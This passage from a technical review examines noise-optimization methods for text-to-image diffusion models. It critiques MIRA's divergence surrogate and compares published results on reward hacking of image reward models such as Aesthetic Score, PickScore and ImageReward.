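1. They replace the divergence between finished images with the divergence between whole sampling trajectories, which is at least as large.
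2. Each sampling step is Gaussian with some mean μ and variance σ_t², so its log-density is −‖x_t − μ‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant.
3. The gradient of this log-density, called the score s, is −(x_t − μ)/σ_t². The log-density therefore equals −σ_t²‖s‖²/2 plus a constant.
4. They subtract the log-densities for z₀ from those for z and drop the factor of ½, which only rescales β.

This gives

D = E[Σ_t σ_t² (‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖²)]

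They describe D as an upper-bound surrogate for the divergence. The derivation requires both scores to refer to the same trajectory, one generated from z. The published algorithm instead runs the sampler from z₀ once and stores the sum S₀ = Σ_t σ_t²‖s‖². At each iteration it runs the sampler from the current z, computes the corresponding sum S, and takes a gradient step on −r + β(S₀ − S).

The quantity S₀ − S cannot be an upper bound on a KL divergence, because a KL divergence is never negative and S₀ − S can be. Swapping z and z₀ reverses its sign, so whenever the two sums differ, one of the two orders gives a negative number. Zhai and colleagues report small negative values and attribute them to sampling error when the true drift is near zero, but S₀ − S can be negative even without sampling error. They also list the tightness of the surrogate as an open question.

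It also follows that the penalty does not pull z back toward z₀. S₀ is a fixed number, so it has no effect on the gradient, and the algorithm maximizes r + βS. The starting noise z₀ matters only because the search begins there.

The meaning of S depends on how the program computes the score. Under the definition in step 3, σ_t²‖s‖² is the squared length, in standard units, of the fresh noise that the sampler adds at step t, so raising S would only lengthen the noise vectors. If the program instead computes the score from the network's noise estimate, as diffusion software usually does, raising S would favor trajectories in which the network estimates more noise. This could help if smooth patterns in z are a problem, because a network that treats them as image content would estimate too little noise. But raising S would be a heuristic, since S would not measure the distance between image distributions.

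### When the image is a fixed function of the noise

If no randomness remains after z, each noise vector gives exactly one image. The KL divergence between two different images is then infinite, so the original objective would impose an infinite penalty on any visible change, whatever the value of β.

In MIRA's main experiments, Zhai and colleagues optimize the injected noise along with the initial noise, as Tang and colleagues do, so nothing random remains. Nothing random remains in their tests on SDXL-Turbo either, which generates the image in a single step. The algorithm still runs in these cases because S₀ − S is finite, but it does not estimate the divergence in the objective.

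The divergence would be finite if the program optimized only the initial noise and drew fresh noise at all later steps. It would also be easier to bound than the derivation suggests. Once the sampler has taken its first step, the later steps depend only on the current noisy image and not on z, so their log-densities cancel. The divergence between trajectories is then

‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖² / (2σ²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the first step. This is never negative, is a true upper bound on the divergence between finished images, and needs only one network call for each noise vector.

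### What MIRA achieved

The method could still work despite the doubts about its derivation. Zhai and colleagues compared it with DNO, the noise optimization method of Tang and colleagues, with the probability regularizer switched on. Both methods ran for 50 iterations on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with 45 prompts that each named an animal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, chose between an optimized picture and an ordinary one, and the last two columns show how often it preferred the optimized picture.

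| Reward | Ordinary images | DNO | MIRA | DNO preferred | MIRA preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.37 | 9.04 | 5.65 | 42% | 60% |
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 76% | 91% |
| Darkness | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 67% | 89% |

DNO raised the Aesthetic Score by 3.7 points, but GPT-4o usually preferred the ordinary images. This is strong evidence that the probability regularizer doesn't prevent reward hacking. MIRA avoided the decline, but it raised the score by less than 0.3, so its advantage may come largely from optimizing less. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary images took a third as long as MIRA and gave a higher Aesthetic Score.

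The brightness and darkness results are more informative. MIRA achieved 87% and 84% of DNO's gains on these rewards, and GPT-4o preferred its images to DNO's in 78% and 64% of cases. However, GPT-4o's instructions somewhat favored MIRA, because they called for soft, natural lighting and warned against vivid colors, oversharpening and completely white or black images, which are typical faults of DNO's results.

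Zhai and colleagues also used their surrogate to track drift during optimization. DNO's drift grew steadily while MIRA's stayed near zero, but this is weak evidence because MIRA optimizes the surrogate itself. A more independent check is CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of images based on their CLIP features. Compared with 900 ordinary images, DNO's results had a CMMD of 0.281 and MIRA's had 0.063. MIRA's images were clearly closer to normal output, but the comparison doesn't match the two methods on reward, and a DNO run stopped early would also have drifted less.

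In another test, they increased the number of sampling steps. DNO's Aesthetic Score rose substantially, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. They interpret DNO's rise as a sign of reward hacking. But with this sampler, every added step gives the optimizer another noise vector to adjust, so the reward would probably rise even without hacking.

The best evidence for MIRA comes from three studies in which Zhai and colleagues asked volunteers which of two images they would rather receive for a given prompt. A tie counted as half a win.

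| Generator and reward | Opponent | Share preferring MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, Aesthetic Score | DNO | 80.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo, HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

The study had 100 participants but only 50 pairs of images, so the choice of prompts alone could produce a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The first result is far too large for that error to explain, but the second is compatible with no difference. The large win also occurred where DNO had pushed the reward furthest. It shows that people disliked DNO's heavily optimized pictures, but not necessarily that constraining images works better than constraining noise at the same reward.

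MIRA had mixed results against methods that sample or select images, given equal running time. GPT-4o chose MIRA's aesthetic images over those of DAS, a sampling method, in only 38% of cases, but chose MIRA's bright and dark images in about 80%.

The weight β balances the same trade-off as the weight of a noise penalty. When Zhai and colleagues raised β in the darkness experiment, the reward fell and the CLIP score rose. They used 0.2 for the Aesthetic Score, 0.5 for HPSv2 and PickScore, 0.8 for darkness and 1 for brightness, so the weight still had to be tuned for each reward even with the constraint on the image.

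### The JPEG test

Zhai and colleagues also adapted MIRA to rewards without gradients, calling this version MIRA-DPO, and tested it on JPEG compression, where a smaller file earns a higher reward. For the prompts "blue pig" and "yellow rabbit", DNO's pictures were almost blank after 50 steps, while MIRA-DPO's still showed the animal. A blank picture compresses extremely well, so DNO's result is a clear case of reward hacking.

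MIRA-DPO optimizes two noise vectors at once. In each iteration, it generates an image from both and labels the one with the smaller file the winner. It then takes a gradient step on

−log sigmoid(β(S₀ − S) for the winner − β(S₀ − S) for the loser)

Minimizing this loss raises the winner's S₀ − S, which is MIRA's measure of drift, so the update increases measured drift instead of limiting it. File size only determines which vector is the winner, so the gradient contains no information about how to make that image's file smaller. The images may have stayed intact because MIRA-DPO optimized the reward less directly than DNO did. Two prompts are also too few to show that the penalty preserved them.

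### Reward hacking with ordinary noise

Even a perfect constraint on the noise would not prevent reward hacking in which the generator works normally but the reward model scores the image too highly. The Gaussian density depends only on the length of the noise vector z, so it can't distinguish noise that produces a good image from noise that produces an overrated one.

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-reward image from N random draws, is the clearest example because every candidate comes from Gaussian noise. The KL divergence of the selected noise from the Gaussian is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or only about 4.5 nats for N = 256. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence of the selected images from the generator's normal output is no larger than that of the noise.

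Selecting images by reward can still favor errors in the reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of an image's real quality and an independent error, both following a standard Gaussian distribution. The highest-reward image out of 100 then has an average reward of about 3.5, but half of that is error, so real quality improves by only 1.8.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of failure and named it verifier hacking. They generated ImageNet pictures with a deterministic sampler and, from up to 256 random draws, kept the one that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested class. As the number of draws grew, the Inception Score, which rewards recognizable images, kept rising, but FID, which measures the distance from real images, eventually got worse. Individual pictures improved, but Ma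 and colleagues attribute the worse FID mainly to the set's loss of variety.

A more direct trade-off appeared with text prompts. Searching too hard for a high Aesthetic Score lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa. A local search, which tries small changes around one starting vector, reduced the problem on ImageNet, but larger changes brought it back. Staying near the starting noise can therefore help, despite Proposition 1, probably because it limits how strongly the search can select for a high score.

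*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example unrelated to variety. Among the pictures compared for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples," ImageReward gave by far the highest score to one that contained a banana. The reward model apparently mishandled the word "without". The image was ordinary and so was the noise, so no test of the noise could have caught the error.

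The same problem arises in generators that don't use Gaussian noise. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) concerns models that build an image from a sequence of discrete tokens. It describes how a search can overfit to the biases of the model that scores the images, and reports the least reward hacking with ImageReward and a large vision-language model.

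Keeping the noise typical limits which flaws a search can exploit, but it protects against rare flaws much better than common ones. If a flaw affects one in 100 ordinary images, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of 256 draws will show it. A flaw that affects one image in a billion will almost never appear in those draws, whereas unconstrained gradient ascent could move straight toward it.

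### Constraints on the images have the same limit

An exact image-space penalty would not solve this problem either, because the reward can overrate a normal image. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes this question for models trained on a learned reward with a KL penalty. If large errors in the reward are rare enough (light-tailed), loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high real quality. If they are more common (heavy-tailed), some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original.

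The second result follows from how slowly the KL divergence grows. Suppose errors above t have probability 1/t², and a model instead produces such images with probability 1/√t. As t grows, its average reward rises by at least about √t, which has no limit, while the divergence is about (1.5 log t)/√t, which shrinks to zero. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this extreme case may not describe current rewards. It also can't arise for a reward with a fixed maximum, although such a reward can still be wrong.

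Experiments on fine-tuned diffusion models give mixed results on how much a KL penalty helps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it mainly delays reward hacking, since models trained with and without it showed similar faults at similar rewards. In *iADD* (2026), the penalty did reduce reward hacking, but a method without it gave the best results. *GARDO* (2025) reports that penalizing only the most uncertain samples, about 10% of the total, was enough to prevent reward hacking. These methods change the generator's weights, so the results may not carry over to noise optimization. They do suggest that a penalty works best where the reward is unreliable, and those cases can't be identified just by measuring how close an image is to the generator's normal output.

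Another remedy is to improve the reward. Ma and colleagues ranked random noise samples by their average rank under the Aesthetic Score, CLIPScore and ImageReward. On FLUX, this raised the overall grade from a separate model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 84.3 to 88.1 out of 100. Its grade for accuracy to the prompt rose from 89.4 to 93.8, and its grade for visual quality rose slightly.

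## Head-to-head tests of reward exploitation

A reward can rise because the images improve or because the optimizer exploits an error in the reward, so a test of the remedies needs a second measure. It also needs to compare methods at similar values of the optimized reward, because a method that barely raises the reward usually looks safe. Two published comparisons nearly meet both conditions. One tests different penalties on FLUX, and the other tests complete methods on two one-step generators.

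### What each measure can miss

Most papers rely on held-out rewards, which are more informative when they fall than when they rise. If the optimized reward rises while a held-out reward falls, the optimized reward is more likely to be wrong, because the optimizer selected for its errors and not for those of the held-out reward. If both rise, the cause may only be an error they share. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* notes that HPS scores correlate strongly with aesthetic judgments, which makes HPS a less independent check on the Aesthetic Score.

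A held-out reward can also be wrong about image quality. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a fine-tuning run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed around training step 160. If optimizing PickScore produced the same oversaturation, a held-out HPSv2 score might rise too.

Prompt-match scores are most useful when the optimized reward ignores the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks training with an object detector, a fine-tuned vision-language model and VQA Score. These tools can reveal a missing object, but a detector may still find a dog in a badly oversaturated picture of one.

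Distribution distances such as FID and CMMD compare whole sets of images, so they can detect a loss of variety that single-image scores cannot. *GARDO* reports a fine-tuned model with a high training reward but poor diversity. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) applies several distances, including KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, to ReNO and other methods. However, these measures count intended changes as drift. If a user asks for brighter pictures, a successful result moves away from the generator's normal output.

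Statistics of the noise measure drift directly, but they miss reward hacking with ordinary noise and favor any penalty that optimizes them.

Human judgments match the definition of reward hacking most closely, but they depend on which images the judges see. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates faults that are visible in a single image, such as garbled text, from gradual drift, which is hard to recognize without the base model's image for the same prompt. The volunteers in MIRA's preference studies compared optimized images with each other, so their choices don't show whether any were better than an unoptimized image. The two comparisons below report no human ratings and rely mainly on held-out rewards.

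### Five penalties on FLUX

Hwang and colleagues ran the same optimizer on FLUX without a penalty and with each of five penalties: KL, kurtosis, norm, the probability regularizer, and their own combination of moments and power spectrum. Each run took 500 steps, or about 10 minutes per image, and they scored the images every 100 steps. All penalties had the same weight relative to the reward gradient.

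One experiment optimized the Aesthetic Score for prompts about animals. The other optimized PickScore for 60 prompts from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that covers shapes, textures, spatial relations and more complex scenes. Both used ImageReward and HPSv2 as held-out rewards. The table shows the results after 500 steps, with PickScore on its usual scale.

| Penalty | Aesthetic Score (optimized) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore (optimized) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
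|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 | 22.46 | 0.48 | 0.275 |
| None | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 | 24.45 | 0.52 | 0.288 |
| KL | 8.14 | 0.42 | 0.274 | 24.64 | 0.41 | 0.288 |
| Kurtosis | 8.05 | 0.80 | 0.292 | 24.59 | 0.53 | 0.286 |
| Norm | 8.15 | 0.77 | 0.288 | 24.85 | 0.53 | 0.295 |
| Probability regularizer | 8.08 | 0.64 | 0.283 | 25.14 | 0.61 | 0.294 |
| Moments and power spectrum | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.293 | 25.48 | 0.59 | 0.303 |

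Optimizing Aesthetic Score without a penalty raised it by 2.1 points while ImageReward fell by more than half, a clear case of exploitation. With a penalty on moments and power spectrum, Aesthetic Score rose even more and ImageReward ended where it had started. The penalty prevented the damage, which is a good result, but the held-out rewards showed no improvement over ordinary images.

At equal reward, the new penalty has only a small lead over the kurtosis and norm penalties. The run with the new penalty reached an Aesthetic Score of 8.11 at step 400, which matches the unpenalized run at step 500. Its ImageReward was then 0.82, compared with 0.35 for the unpenalized run, 0.80 for kurtosis and 0.77 for norm at nearly the same Aesthetic Score. The 0.02 difference from kurtosis is not meaningful, because ImageReward varied between 0.75 and 0.88 across checkpoints in the new penalty's run.

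The kurtosis penalty's good result is surprising because it doesn't control the mean or length of the noise. The KL penalty controls both but did much worse. The ranking therefore doesn't match how thoroughly each penalty tests for Gaussian noise.

Part of this may be because each penalty's gradient is scaled to the size of the reward's gradient. The penalty then keeps pushing the noise even near the penalty's minimum, and can overshoot back and forth. That disturbance might itself make exploitation harder, but the comparison doesn't include a control run with random pushes of the same size to test this.

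Without a penalty, ImageReward fell from 0.83 to 0.40 by step 100, which was 89% of its total loss. Hwang and colleagues nevertheless describe the decline in the held-out rewards as steady. The Aesthetic Score had made only 19% of its eventual gain by step 100, so stopping then would not have prevented most of the harm.

If the gradient limit applied to the whole gradient, the noise could have moved a distance of at most about 1 by that point, too little to make it atypical in any direction. The damage would then have to come from the optimizer exploiting the Aesthetic Score, and the penalties would have helped by changing the path the optimizer took. If each entry of the gradient was clipped separately, the noise could have moved much further, and atypical noise could still be the cause.

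### The same penalties with PickScore

Optimizing PickScore did much less harm. Even without a penalty, ImageReward rose slightly and HPSv2 rose clearly. HPSv2 is so similar to PickScore that its rise is weak evidence, but the images showed no sign of the collapse seen with the Aesthetic Score.

The probability regularizer and the new penalty both reached a PickScore of 25.14, but the new penalty got there faster, in 400 steps rather than 500. At that score, the regularizer had the higher ImageReward (0.61 to 0.56), while the new penalty had the higher HPSv2 (0.300 to 0.294). Which method produced better images therefore depends on the held-out reward used, and ImageReward is the more independent of the two.

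Hwang and colleagues claim that their method beats the norm penalty and the probability regularizer at every checkpoint. This holds for the optimized rewards and for HPSv2, but not for ImageReward. In the Aesthetic Score run, both other methods had slightly higher ImageReward scores at step 200, and the norm penalty scored higher again at step 300. The probability regularizer also had a higher ImageReward score at the end of the PickScore run.

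With only 60 prompts, such small differences are hard to interpret. If ImageReward scores have a standard deviation of about one point across prompts, an average over 60 prompts has a standard error of about 0.13. Comparing methods on the same prompts reduces the error, but the published averages don't show by how much.

### ImageReward on SDXL-Turbo and DMD2

When Chang and Ye introduced ZeNOVA, they compared it with other complete methods. Three of these follow gradients: ReNO with its norm penalty, ORIGEN with Langevin sampling, and MoNO with its restricted movement on a sphere. The baseline was best-of-K selection from ordinary draws.

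When one preference reward guided the search, the other served as the held-out reward. The next table shows the runs that optimized ImageReward.

| Method | SDXL-Turbo: ImageReward | SDXL-Turbo: held-out PickScore | DMD2: ImageReward | DMD2: held-out PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1.05 | 22.88 | 0.57 | 21.43 |
| Best-of-K | 1.69 | 23.28 | 1.65 | 22.17 |
| ReNO | 1.74 | 22.96 | 1.38 | 20.99 |
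| ORIGEN | 1.82 | 21.18 | 1.27 | 19.70 |
| MoNO | 1.68 | 23.02 | 1.28 | 21.07 |
| ZeNOVA | 1.81 | 23.36 | 1.77 | 22.40 |

The comparison between ORIGEN and ZeNOVA on SDXL-Turbo is the most informative because their optimized rewards were almost identical. ORIGEN's held-out PickScore was 1.7 points below that of ordinary images, while ZeNOVA's was 0.5 points above. A 1.7-point gap corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the ordinary image about 85% of the time. The Aesthetic Score, which neither method optimized, showed the same pattern, falling from 6.03 to 5.16 for ORIGEN and rising to 6.13 for ZeNOVA.

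ReNO and MoNO did no measurable damage on SDXL-Turbo, but hardly any of their reward gain carried over to PickScore. Best-of-K had about the same ImageReward as these two methods and a higher held-out score, with no risk of drift. ZeNOVA beat best-of-K by only 0.08 on the held-out score, and Chang and Ye give no error estimates.

On DMD2, all three gradient methods scored below ordinary images on the held-out score. They also scored below best-of-K on ImageReward, the reward they were optimizing, which suggests that their searches worked badly. Unreliable gradients, which Kim and colleagues suspected in ORIGEN, could explain this, as could unsuitable step sizes. The DMD2 results are therefore stronger evidence that these particular runs were flawed than that gradient methods inevitably exploit the reward.

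### PickScore on the same generators

The held-out scores mostly rose when PickScore was the target and ImageReward the check:

| Method | SDXL-Turbo: PickScore | SDXL-Turbo: held-out ImageReward | DMD2: PickScore | DMD2: held-out ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 21.54 | 0.53 | 20.45 | 0.34 |
| Best-of-K | 23.19 | 0.89 | 22.05 | 0.89 |
| ReNO | 25.10 | 0.78 | 23.40 | 0.54 |
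| ORIGEN | 24.23 | 0.93 | 21.86 | 0.25 |
| MoNO | 24.63 | 0.77 | 23.15 | 0.36 |
| ZeNOVA | 23.46 | 1.03 | 22.64 | 0.92 |

Only ORIGEN on DMD2 scored below ordinary images. On SDXL-Turbo, ORIGEN had a better held-out score than ReNO and MoNO, although it had done worse than both with ImageReward. So the same method can look safe or harmful depending on the reward.

Much of the extra PickScore from gradients did not carry over to ImageReward, which was held out. On SDXL-Turbo, ReNO raised PickScore more than twice as much as best-of-K did, but best-of-K raised ImageReward more. For each point of PickScore gained, ImageReward rose by 0.22 points with best-of-K, 0.26 with ZeNOVA and 0.07 with ReNO. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference, because even real improvements probably become harder to find at high rewards.

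Chang and Ye conclude that gradient methods are prone to reward hacking. The ImageReward results support this more strongly than the PickScore results, where the gradient methods reached higher rewards than ZeNOVA. A plot of held-out score against optimized reward at each step would show whether ReNO matched ZeNOVA's held-out score when it passed a PickScore of 23.46, but the table contains only final values.

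The table also can't isolate the effect of controlling the noise. Chang and Ye included natural evolution strategies, a standard gradient-free search, which they ran without constraining the length of the noise. With ImageReward as the target, it raised the held-out PickScore to 23.09 on SDXL-Turbo and 21.80 on DMD2, higher than every gradient method. Its ImageReward was lower than theirs on SDXL-Turbo but slightly higher than that of ORIGEN and MoNO on DMD2. An optimizer without exact gradients may be worse at finding the reward model's errors, whether or not it keeps the noise Gaussian.

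### Equal budgets and unequal conditions

Chang and Ye gave each method the same number of reward evaluations, 400 for ImageReward and 800 for PickScore. For ImageReward, ZeNOVA used 16 evaluations in each of 25 iterations. The gradient methods make a full update with a backward pass for every evaluation, so they took 400 or 800 steps.

This gave the gradient methods at least as much computation as ZeNOVA, but it also ran them far longer than intended. ReNO normally runs for at most 50 steps. Min and colleagues also ran ORIGEN for 50 steps, and Shi and colleagues ran MoNO, which they designed for variety, for at most four rounds. More steps give every optimizer a better chance to find errors in the reward. A fair test of exploitation would also have included each method's recommended stopping point.

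ReNO also lost the protection of combining several rewards, because these tests optimized one reward at a time. The norm penalty on FLUX was also tested with one reward at a time. Hwang and colleagues label this method "ReNO", but they borrowed only the penalty and ran it for 500 steps.

The settings are also uncertain. Chang and Ye list step sizes for ZeNOVA but not for ReNO, ORIGEN or MoNO, and they don't state K for best-of-K. They set the temperature to 0.001 for most rewards "unless specified", but don't say whether this applied to ORIGEN, which originally used 0.625.

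ORIGEN's results suggest that its temperature was lowered below 0.625. At 0.625, a gain of 2.7 points in PickScore, which ORIGEN achieved on SDXL-Turbo, makes noise only about 75 times as likely. Best-of-K gained just 1.7 points, so if K was in the hundreds, noise that gains 2.7 points must be too rare for a factor of 75 to make it typical. A much lower temperature would explain the gain, but it would also remove most of the protection that sampling offers against exploitation.

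In Min and colleagues' orientation test, ORIGEN had a higher held-out PickScore than ReNO, at 22.4 versus 21.2 for single objects and 22.5 versus 22.3 for several objects. The ImageReward run on SDXL-Turbo gave the opposite ranking, with ORIGEN 1.8 points behind. The tests used different rewards, generators, numbers of steps and probably temperatures, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither ranking can be assumed to hold elsewhere.

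In each of these comparisons, the designers of the winning method also chose the settings for its rivals. This could favor their method even without bad faith, because people know best how to tune their own method. Using one penalty weight for every method, as in the FLUX test, avoids some favoritism, but that weight can still suit some penalties better than others. Hwang and colleagues don't report searching for the best weight for each.

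The prompt sets are also fairly small. Chang and Ye selected 200 prompts at random from existing collections, which is an improvement on 60 but still leaves differences like the 0.08 between ZeNOVA and best-of-K uncertain. Their ImageReward and PickScore runs used prompts from different collections, so the reward was not the only difference between the runs.

Both comparisons also omit important methods. The FLUX test covers penalties but no sampling methods or hard constraints. The ZeNOVA table omits ZeNO, probability regularizers, and power-spectrum penalties. Neither reports the length or power spectrum of the optimized noise from these runs, so we can't tell whether a held-out score fell because the noise left the Gaussian distribution.

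A limited literature search found no independent replication of either comparison. The work on FLUX and ORIGEN comes from one research group at KAIST, a university in South Korea. ZeNO and ZeNOVA come from another group there, which also includes Kim and colleagues, who train a network to correct the noise in advance.
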